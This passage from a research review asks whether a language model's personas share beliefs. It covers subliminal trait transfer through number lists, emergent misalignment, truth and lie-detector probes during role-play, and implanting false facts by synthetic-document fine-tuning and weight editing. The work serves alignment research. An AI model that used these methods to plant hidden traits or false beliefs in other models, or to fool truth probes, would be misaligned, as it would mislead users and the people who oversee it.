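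Other results are weaker. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores attention heads by how well they signal that an answer is faithful to the supplied context. Between two unrelated models, Vicuna and Mistral, the scores correlated at only 0.10, or 0.31 after the researchers aligned the models' activations with a rotation. A probe for deception in *Rift* (2026) transferred better, with an average score of 0.82 when both the model family and the prompt format changed. But this result was less certain when the researchers controlled for text length, so the probe may partly respond to features of the prompt.

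### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, tests for much finer similarity. In the standard set-up, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

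Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student had the same starting weights, but not when the two had independent ones, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. (For a language model, the starting weights are usually those of the base model before fine-tuning.) A simple case shows why sharing them helps. Suppose the teacher differs from the common starting point by a small change Δ in its weights. Its outputs then shift by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

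Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whether the data are about cats or numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a closely aligned vector. The vector makes the model favour cats, but it also changes the numbers the model writes, in ways that differ between models. Steering an OLMo model with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits.

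Later experiments show that different starting weights weaken the effect but don't always prevent it. Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
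|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Among OLMo models, sharing starting weights helped transfer no more than sharing training text did. Part of the signal may be just how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, lists that kept only those frequencies preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model.

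Larger models show the same gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 59.8% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron student with a different base model did not improve.

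Separately trained models therefore share few of the accidental links between numbers and cats that copies of one model share. This is compatible with the success of translated embeddings and probes, because two models can represent the same texts as similar, and largely the same answers as true, even when a small change to their weights has quite different side effects in each.

Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. Under that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about animals, compared with 1% when the instruction said it was Qwen. The result shows that fine-tuning can attach a trait to one named identity and hardly affect another that uses the same weights, although a favourite animal isn't a belief about the world.

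### How different models arrange their personas

Researchers can also compare the characters that different models play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five prompts for each. In every role, each model answered 240 questions, including how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which made 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether the answers were in character. The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the suitable answers, which gave them a vector for each role. (A role could have two vectors, one for answers fully in character and one for answers in which the model still called itself an AI.)

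Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A few directions explained most of the differences between roles. According to *Where is the Mind?*, 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

Components from different models can't be compared directly, because the models' activations are in different spaces. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated the cosine between a component and every role vector in the same model, which gave them a list of where each role falls along the component. They then correlated the lists from different models.

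| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 |

The first component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant is close to the evaluators and consultants. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. This direction is similar to the first component in all three models. When they ran the answers through the pre-trained version of Gemma, before post-training, the components were nearly identical, so the arrangement probably comes from human writing rather than each company's post-training.

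Some of the agreement may come from the text of the answers. Any model writes differently as a bard than as a consultant, and the activations come from those replies. Running the same answers through untrained networks would show how much this contributes.

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compared directions for ten properties, including refusal, flattery and sentiment, by their similarity to 300 reference prompts. The average cosine was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma and these four. The researchers chose the layers that made the families most alike, so the 0.79 is probably somewhat high. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a direction for a flattering persona in Llama produced similar flattery when translated into Qwen. But *How Far Do Persona Effects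 Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that a persona's effects on other models' answers predict its effects on a given model only moderately well.

Convergence between models thus extends, at least roughly, to the range of characters they can play. The models share an arrangement of many personas, but this doesn't show whether the personas share beliefs. Averaging over 240 questions removes most of what a character says about any one subject, so the role vectors mainly reflect manner and outlook. The vectors for a pirate and a consultant could be far apart because the two talk so differently, even if the model treats the same astronomy as true under both. The model could also switch beliefs about the Sun between a medieval astronomer and a modern one, yet place them close together because both are methodical scholars.

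## Reading a model's truth signals while it plays a character

Unlike a role vector, a truth probe scores one statement at a time, so it can help test whether a model treats a particular claim as true while it plays a character. Two studies from 2026 used truth probes during role-play. Their results look contradictory, but the researchers asked about different things. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing Charles Darwin or Marie Curie mostly keeps its modern view of what is true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the signal for truth can reverse within a few exchanges. A third study suggests that one model can have both kinds of signal.

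### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher needs statements whose truth is not in doubt, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". The researcher feeds each one to the model, records the activation vector h at a chosen layer, usually at the statement's last token, and looks for a vector w and a number b such that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

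is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it leaves the language model's own weights alone. Researchers call w the truth direction, and w·h + b is the probe's score for a statement. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that large language models represent truth along an approximately linear direction of this kind. Later studies, including that of Sturgeon and colleagues, train their probes on the same lists of statements.

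Each layer has thousands of activations, so some direction will separate almost any small set of statements. It is therefore better to test the probe on subjects absent from its training data. Sturgeon and colleagues trained on 1,600 statements, leaving out one dataset at a time. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored a true statement from the missing dataset above a false one about 85% of the time. Including negated statements in the training data, such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", also prevents the probe from succeeding just by responding to the association between Krasnodar and Russia.

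Raw scores are hard to compare between settings, because chat formatting alone can move them all up or down. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore often use a calibrated score,

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F),

where s is the raw score and m_F and m_T are the average scores of known false and known true statements. A typical falsehood has a z of 0 and a typical truth a z of 1. If the two averages are −2 and 3, a statement that scores −1 has a z of 0.2. When training raises the z of a false statement, they call the rise "lift".

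### Historical figures and their mistakes

It is hard to say what a fictional villain such as Voldemort thinks is true, so Sturgeon and colleagues built their main test from ten historical people and five typical figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They generated 120 statements of several kinds for each. The table gives examples for Darwin.

| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
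| False today | A luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood, which cover similar topics.

The researchers set up each character in four ways. They described the person in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). They put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the context, without giving a name. They fine-tuned models on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, the most thorough method, which starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers in character over its usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character. The first two methods leave the weights unchanged, so the researchers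 could compare two personas of the same model. With the last two, they were comparing a model with a retrained version of itself.

With the system prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time, but the probe readings changed only partly. At layer 56, the probe's raw score for falsehoods the character would accept rose by 0.86 relative to falsehoods the character would reject. Raw scores are log-odds, so this multiplies the relative odds of "true" by about 2.4. With 32 biographical facts, the gain was 0.46. Even so, the accepted falsehoods scored outside the range of true statements and close to the rejected falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play is shallow.

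If Darwin's beliefs had replaced the model's, the truth readings for true statements that Darwin would have rejected should also have fallen. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant drop under prompting, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The readings come from layer 30, and in the researchers' own check, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30 of Llama. At layer 56, it ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time. The statements the researchers tested were also not matched by topic.

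Some of the gain may have little to do with the character. On Llama, biographical facts about *other* historical people had about three quarters of the effect of the right person's facts, again at layer 30. On Qwen 3 8B, where the probe works well with chat formatting, only the right person's facts produced a gain (1.18). But one set of neutral encyclopedia-style facts changed the same measure by −2.24, so irrelevant context can move these readings further than a role does.

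### Fine-tuning, character training and emergent misalignment

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models with emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues coined the term for an effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. Sturgeon and colleagues then scored false statements in 13 categories, including two they call "historical evil", which deny past atrocities or praise the people responsible.

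They also tested behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Change in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
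|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 (layer 30) | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 on historical-evil claims | 56% | 82% |

The probe figures measure slightly different things. The +0.05 is the rise in z for falsehoods the character would accept. The +0.124 is how much z rose for those falsehoods relative to matched ones the character would reject. On that second measure, character training scored +0.201 at layer 56, and ordinary persona fine-tuning stayed within 0.04 of zero. The +0.28 is also a direct rise in z, but for different claims.

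The 56% figure also needs careful interpretation because it covers all 13 categories, including plain mistakes such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned model defended these mistakes at high rates too, although their probe scores rose by only about 0.01. Across the categories, the rate of defence did not correlate significantly with the change in probe score. A general tendency to defend any statement doesn't fully explain this, because the model defended true statements only 35% of the time. But defending a falsehood is poor evidence that the model had come to mark it as true.

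The results for persona fine-tuning are more coherent. These models defended 65% of claims that are true and that the character would accept, 14% of the character's mistakes and 0.5% of the matched falsehoods. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary, "Darwin" asserts that the aether carries light and then, when challenged, replies that he is no physicist and should not have sounded so certain, so the model gives up the claim while staying in character. The prompt for Darwin also describes him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, so the model may partly be following that description when it retreats. The pattern also holds for individual statements, with the model defending about 7% of those with a probe score one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

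Character training changed the models more. It raised the probe scores of the character's mistakes and lowered those of modern truths that the character would have rejected. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. So how strongly a role affects a model seems to depend on how a developer creates the role. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between ordinary character fine-tuning and emergent misalignment. After each was trained on 7,049 examples, a Llama model playing Ada Lovelace defended 3% of its false claims and a misaligned one defended 46%.

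These results show that training can change what a model marks as true, but not whether the change applies to every character the retrained model can play.

### When the truth direction turns

Fine-tuning can also change *how* a model marks truth. To measure this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each retrained model and calculated the cosine between the new probe's direction and the original's. The table gives the cosines for Llama and the equivalent angles.

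| Original model compared with | Layer | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 30 | 0.97 | 14° |
| Persona fine-tuning | 56 | 0.82 | 35° |
| Emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 | 55° |
| Character training | 56 | 0.40 | 66° |

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the 0.97 with the 0.58 and suggest that emergent misalignment reshapes a worldview while persona fine-tuning only selects a character. But the two figures come from different layers. At layer 56 the contrast is smaller, and character training turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did, so rotation doesn't distinguish emergent misalignment. Some of each angle may also be noise, and one could estimate how much by training two probes on different statements in the same unaltered model.

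A rotated direction means the model's encoding has changed, but a model could re-encode every fact and still represent the same claims as true. To test whether rotation explained the results, the researchers scored the misaligned model with the original probe on the original scale. The rise for claims denying atrocities was 0.48, compared with 0.29 for the new probe, so rotation didn't create it. For character training, the gain for the character's mistakes at layer 56 was always positive, but its size depended much more on the method. It was 0.04 with the original probe and scale, 0.20 with a new probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale.

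### Conversations that reverse the signal

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions instead of statements. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded its activations at that word. They trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones and summed up its readings as a margin,

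margin = Σ [s(q, right answer) − s(q, wrong answer)],

where s is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions q. If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −3, that question adds 5. A negative margin means that the wrong answers look more factual to the probe than the right ones.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. The margin then became negative for basic science questions. The probe had evidently learned something closer to "the answer called for here" than to truth. So they retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included in the data and labelled according to the real facts, and used this more robust version from then on.

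The margin still reversed in longer conversations. In one script, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, kept roughly their original margin. Gemma had not written either script, but the result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version, and there was little change in a 4-billion-parameter one.

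The clearest sign of role-play came from a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, in which one says it is conscious and the other denies it. The signal swung back and forth as the model voiced each side. In the chakra conversation, a final exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the signal part of the way back. Stories had much less effect. The signal hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and it changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the signal follows the role the model is playing at that moment, and they prefer this interpretation to a change in the model's beliefs.

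A reversed signal can mean reversed beliefs or a reversed encoding, as with the pirate whose marks for truth had all changed sign. The model's answers did change along with the signal. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts only slipped from 99% to 95%. The generic facts show that the encoding did not reverse for every subject. But it may have changed for chakras. The researchers found a direction that pushed the model towards answering "Yes" in an empty context, and after the chakra conversation the same push made it answer "No" more often. (They applied it just before the answer, so it is not the same signal as the one in the margin.)

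### How far the studies conflict

Many of the questions that reversed were about the speaker. "Do you experience qualia?" has a different correct answer for a fictional conscious machine than for an ordinary chatbot, just as "Are you married?" can have a different answer for an actor than for the actor's character. A model could keep one set of world beliefs and still change its answer, because the role changes whom "you" refers to. Sturgeon and colleagues avoid this problem by using statements about aether and continents, whose truth doesn't depend on who is speaking. The change of speaker is a weaker explanation for the chakra questions, to the extent that they concern how the world works.

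The roles also differed in strength. A system prompt tells the model that it is Darwin but doesn't mention aether, so the model has to infer Darwin's opinion. The chakra conversation also gives the model a character, but in it the model spends several turns asserting the same false claims that the researchers ask about. Repetition alone probably isn't enough to produce a strong effect, since the stories had a weak one, but the stories were about different subjects and took up a single exchange.

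A third difference is where the researchers read the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn and read the activations at its last token. Because a model might well judge its own statements from within its role but a user's from outside it, they scored the statements again in the assistant's turn. They report that the results did not change significantly, but they give no figures, so it's unclear how small the change was. Their result makes it unlikely that whose turn contains the statement explains the disagreement alone. It doesn't rule out an effect of the other conditions in the Gemma study, where the model had just answered a question after a long conversation.

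*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) later tested prompted characters on the main models from both earlier studies. The researchers collected answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly, then placed the assistant's answer and the character's answer after the same instruction to play the character. A probe should score the assistant's answer higher if it tracks the assistant's beliefs, and the character's answer higher if it tracks the role.

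They tested eight existing probes and a new one. For the new probe, they added training examples in which the instruction requires a wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?", and labelled the factually correct answer as true. The table shows how often four of the probes scored a true answer above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Probe | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
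|---|---|---|---|
| Statements as plain text | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Asking "Did you lie?" afterwards | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In Gemma 4, one probe nearly always scores the truth higher, while another usually scores the character's falsehood higher. The first two studies conflict less than they appear to if a model's activations contain both kinds of information, because which one a probe picks up then depends on its training data and on where the activations are read. On Llama, for example, reading the activations at the end-of-turn token instead of the statement's last token raised the plain-text probe's result from 0.61 to 0.90.

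The new probe's success is good evidence that a model playing a flat-earther still distinguishes what the assistant would call true from what it would call false. But the assistant's and the character's answers also differ in style, so the probe could be responding partly to that. Asked about the Moon landing, for instance, the assistant mentions expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist says the government obviously faked it. The new probe learned from bland sentences about cities and chemical symbols, so it had little opportunity to learn style directly. True answers written in the character's voice would be a stricter test.

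The study also does not overturn the Gemma result. Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on examples with reversed answers, but it still reversed in longer conversations. Nobody has yet shown that the new probe would stay reliable in such conversations.

### What else a probe might be tracking

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, describes practical and conceptual obstacles to reading beliefs from activations. One of their points, as Steele and colleagues summarise it, is that tests that rely on coherence alone can be fragile. Beliefs should be coherent, so a statement and its negation shouldn't both count as true. But "an astronomer in 1500 would have accepted this" is coherent in the same way, so coherence alone can't distinguish it from belief.

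The objection is strong against contrast-consistent search, a method that uses unlabelled yes-or-no questions to look for a direction that answers them consistently. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times on Gemma and kept the 70 runs that did well on generic questions in an empty context. After a conversation, many of those 70 did worse than chance even on generic questions. Probes trained on labelled facts are steadier, but the labels rule out other properties the probe might be tracking only if those properties differ from truth in the training data.

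The probe may respond to how plausible a claim sounds rather than whether it is true. After persona fine-tuning on Llama, the falsehoods that a character would accept had an average z of 0.43. Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, far above a typical falsehood. Plausibility could explain this, since "light travels through an aether" sounds more reasonable than "Paris is in Germany". Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might track coherence or likelihood. Measuring *changes* in score cancels out any fixed difference in plausibility, but a role can also change how plausible a claim is, since aether is a more natural subject in a text by Darwin than in one by a modern physicist.

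They also tested whether the probe was just detecting what the character would say, by training a separate classifier to tell falsehoods the character would accept from ones he would reject. The classifier was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. So the model represents what Darwin would endorse, but that isn't mainly what the truth probe detects.

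A probe might also track how likely the model is to write an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. Post-training makes true answers likely, so truth and likelihood usually go together. Von Klinski and colleagues separated them with a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. By the last question, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 99.9% on average. On Llama, the plain-text truth probe still scored the right answer higher 98% of the time, which is strong evidence that this probe doesn't just track likelihood. On Gemma 4, the figure was only 59%.

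The same probe failed a test that set correctness against following instructions. The researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama, the probe scored the correct answer higher only 7% of the time. This matters for role-play because a character's false statements also follow instructions. The new probe passed this test and the quiz, although its training data had prepared it for both.

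A deeper worry is that a truth direction may partly reflect which statements tend to appear together, as with the two camps of astronomers in the co-occurrence example. Lampinen and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Ravfogel and others, who argue that a model can develop such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. That could explain why a conversation full of claims about chakras makes further claims about them look factual. The probe would then be measuring a useful clue to truth, but one that can mislead when the model plays a role.

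A model may not have a single truth direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes work by Ying and colleagues, who argue that some directions mark truth across many subjects while others do so only within one. So when a probe fails on a new persona, the cause may be an unfamiliar subject rather than a different belief.

### The model's verdict and a character's belief

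If both kinds of information are present, the kind that changes with the role may only record what the character thinks. Research using stories shows that models can record characters' beliefs. In the title of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, which refers to the beliefs of "self and others", "self" means an all-knowing reader of the story. In one story, Noor's colleague swaps the milk and the text states what is really in the jug, so the experiment doesn't involve anything the model learned in training.

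Their interventions suggest that the record of the facts is the stronger of the two. Pushing the activations towards "Noor believes this" hardly changed Mistral-7B's answers. Pushing them away from "this is true in the story" raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 49%. A direction that combined the two worked best and also helped on other tasks. When the model had to infer a character's belief from their actions, this direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 38%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, later work found that larger or instruction-tuned models represent beliefs more reliably.

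Steele and colleagues also found that when a text gives both Anna's belief about the colour of a cup and its real colour, models usually complete a neutral prompt such as "The cup is" with the real colour. They also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model must infer from what Anna saw. In two models without instruction tuning, the directions that controlled one kind of belief had 74 to 97% of their usual effect on the other. In their companion paper, a similar intervention changed a model's inferences separately from its reports.

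All these characters appear in the third person. Von Klinski and colleagues tested role-play by having the model itself play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions left the model free to agree or disagree with her. In Gemma 4, the plain-text truth probe scored 13 above 42 in almost every comparison, while the new probe always scored 42 higher. So a model can represent both a character's mistake and the correct answer while playing that character. However, the prompt states the mistake, and almost any model can answer 7 × 6 correctly. Darwin's physics is a harder case, because the model has to supply both the old theory and the modern one from memory.

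### Which kinds of sharing a probe can show

Probes are best at testing for a shared encoding. The new probe's success with 15 characters in three models is good evidence that the encoding is at least partly shared. Fictional characters were the hardest, and for the wizard in Gemma 3 the result fell to 0.69. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with its knowledge of the real world. When a probe fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe might have relied on obedience or style all along.

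To establish shared content, a researcher also has to show that the signal reflects what the model itself represents as true and that the model uses it. The evidence is encouraging for ordinary prompted roles, where the signal for modern truth persists. Persona-trained models also often abandon the character's mistakes when challenged, but the challenges tested what the models said. None of the three studies changed the truth signal during a role to see whether the character's reasoning changed with it. A model playing Darwin might therefore reason from modern physics, or it might represent modern physics in a form researchers can read but not use it.

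Probes can't show that a model's characters share one store of facts, because duplicate stores would give the same readings. To test this, a researcher has to change a fact through one character and see whether it changes for another.

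## Teaching a belief to one character and testing the others

A researcher could invent a valley and fine-tune a language model on text in which a geologist explains that the valley was once a lake. The researcher would then ask the model about the valley while it plays a farmer, a lawyer and the ordinary assistant. If the model uses the same stored information for every character, its answers in these roles should also mention the lake, and should reason from it when someone asks where to dig for fossil fish. If the model stores the geologist's information separately, its answers in the other roles may not reflect the lake at all.

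### What each arrangement predicts

One way to score such an experiment is with a transfer ratio,

T = (rise in belief under an untaught persona) / (rise in belief under the taught persona).

Suppose the geologist relies on the lake in 80% of relevant answers after training, up from 10%, and the farmer does so in 66%, also up from 10%. The farmer's rise is 56 points and the geologist's is 70, so T = 56/70 = 0.8. Dividing by the geologist's rise keeps T from being low just because training implanted the fact weakly.

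If the model has a single store, T should be close to 1 for every persona that would know about the valley, as with the forecast of 0.82 in the earlier example of the geologist and the farmer. If it has unconnected stores, T should be close to 0. But the outcome also depends on where training writes the fact.

| Arrangement | Where training writes the lake | Who then relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| One store | The store | Every persona that would know about the valley |
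| Separate stores | The geologist's store | The geologist and perhaps similar characters |
| Separate stores | All of them | Every persona that would know about the valley |
| One store with exceptions | The common store | Every such persona without an exception of its own |
| One store with exceptions | An exception for the geologist | Only the geologist |

If the belief about the lake spreads to every persona, the researcher could check whether training stored several copies of it by looking for a small change to the weights that makes the farmer forget the lake while the geologist remembers it. Finding one would suggest two records, or at least two routes to the same record.

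If only the geologist says the lake exists, the personas may still share one store of information. The model may have learned only that the geologist believes in the lake, which is enough to predict the training text. Asking the farmer what the geologist thinks would test this. If the farmer can report the geologist's belief without sharing it, the farmer is using information that both personas have, but that information is about the geologist rather than the valley.

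Training can also produce a new answer by changing which character the model plays. This changes many answers at once, and the old ones should return when the prompt asks for a different character. If training instead changes a fact in a store that the characters share, only a few answers change, but they change for many characters. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask several unrelated characters about both the taught fact and things that weren't taught.

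### Facts implanted through documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough work on implanted facts. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and measured how deeply the model believed them. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

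The researchers' most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another model generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, written as if the false fact were true. In one set, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then trained the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried persuasive system prompts and direct edits to the weights.

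Besides asking models for the fact, the tests gave them tasks to which it was relevant. For the cake, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Document-trained models usually answered in line with the implanted facts, and so did models with a persuasive prompt. Other tests challenged the facts. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the implanted facts under these challenges, while document-trained models mostly kept to them, except for some of the most implausible ones.

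Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on plain questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. So the document-trained models were probably not just pretending.

In this experiment, the model learned from the prose of journalists and textbook writers, then answered as an assistant. That is good evidence that the assistant can use what the model learns from text in other voices. But because the 40,000 documents were in many voices, they could have updated one shared store of beliefs or several separate ones, and the main tests didn't question other characters. A simple follow-up would be to have the model play a ship's cook, a nervous father and a food chemist, and ask each for a cake recipe. If the shared store has changed, all three should set the oven to 450°F and still get other facts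 about baking right.

Document variety also matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models that saw only paraphrases did about as well on direct questions, but were much less likely to use the fact in their reasoning when asked indirectly. Teaching a belief through a single persona could easily have the same weakness. If the farmer failed to infer anything from the lake, the researcher would have to check whether the geologist could.

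Some of the beliefs also depended on the question. The model that had been taught the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it, even though the persona was the same. A disagreement between two personas therefore means little unless it is larger than the disagreement between two kinds of question put to the same persona. The correct law of gravity also seems to have remained in the model alongside the false one, which fits the earlier calculation that a large network has room to store famous facts more than once.

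Document training has side effects that could mislead a test across personas. The simplest version made models bring up the implanted subject in barely related answers, so a pirate persona might mention oven temperatures without holding a settled view about them. Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing in the web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict.

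In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a different side effect. Training models on documents about one false fact made them worse at telling 24 real things from 24 fictional ones when asked whether each was real. A model could therefore accept the taught fact under every persona because it had become more credulous in general. Asking each persona about invented things that were absent from the training would detect this.

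### A belief that lasts as long as the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment shows that one set of weights can treat a statement as known in one context and not in another. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in a labelled slot in the prompt before each document. They then filled the slot with a false fact the model had never seen and asked it questions. They counted an answer as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the slot as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

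They examined the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into words. In the original model, a false fact in the slot brought up words such as "false" and "wrong", but in the trained model it did so no more than a true fact did. By this measure, the trained model wasn't internally treating the statement as false, even though it had never stored the statement in its weights.

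A persona description could work like the slot. The word "Darwin" in a prompt might call up a set of old beliefs, which the model would use as its own until the next prompt asked for the assistant. This is the arrangement with exceptions, and the experiment makes it more plausible, though the researchers trained the model specifically to behave this way.

Beliefs in the slot were weaker when challenged. When a user asked the model whether it was sure and then cited authorities against it, the model gave up these facts more readily than a document-trained model did. A test across personas should therefore include a challenge. If the farmer mentions the lake as readily as the geologist but abandons the belief much sooner, the two may not hold it in the same way.

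### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing changes chosen weights directly, so it would seem to be the cleanest test of shared storage, because no character has to teach the fact. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a table in which an activation for the subject of a sentence (the key) retrieves information about the object (the value). An edit links the old key to a new value, such as the ideal temperature for cakes to 450°F.

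The edits rarely carried over to a fact's logical consequences. Edited models often picked up one aspect of a fact without the rest, and did poorly on indirect questions and when challenged. Making the same edit in many wordings didn't consistently help. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which works best on short statements, because the implanted facts were detailed stories that the researchers had to break into separate sentences. Still, if an edit doesn't change the assistant's own inferences, there is no reason to expect it to change those of another character, such as a pirate.

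Even a perfect edit might fail under a new persona for a reason unrelated to separate stores. Slocum and colleagues point out that the activation AlphaEdit uses as a key contains information about all the preceding text in the sentence. A persona description would presumably affect it too. In the simplest edit of this kind, a weight matrix W returns Wk for the key k, and the researcher wants it to return v instead. The smallest change that achieves this is

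W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k).

If a persona turns the key into kₚ, the edited matrix returns

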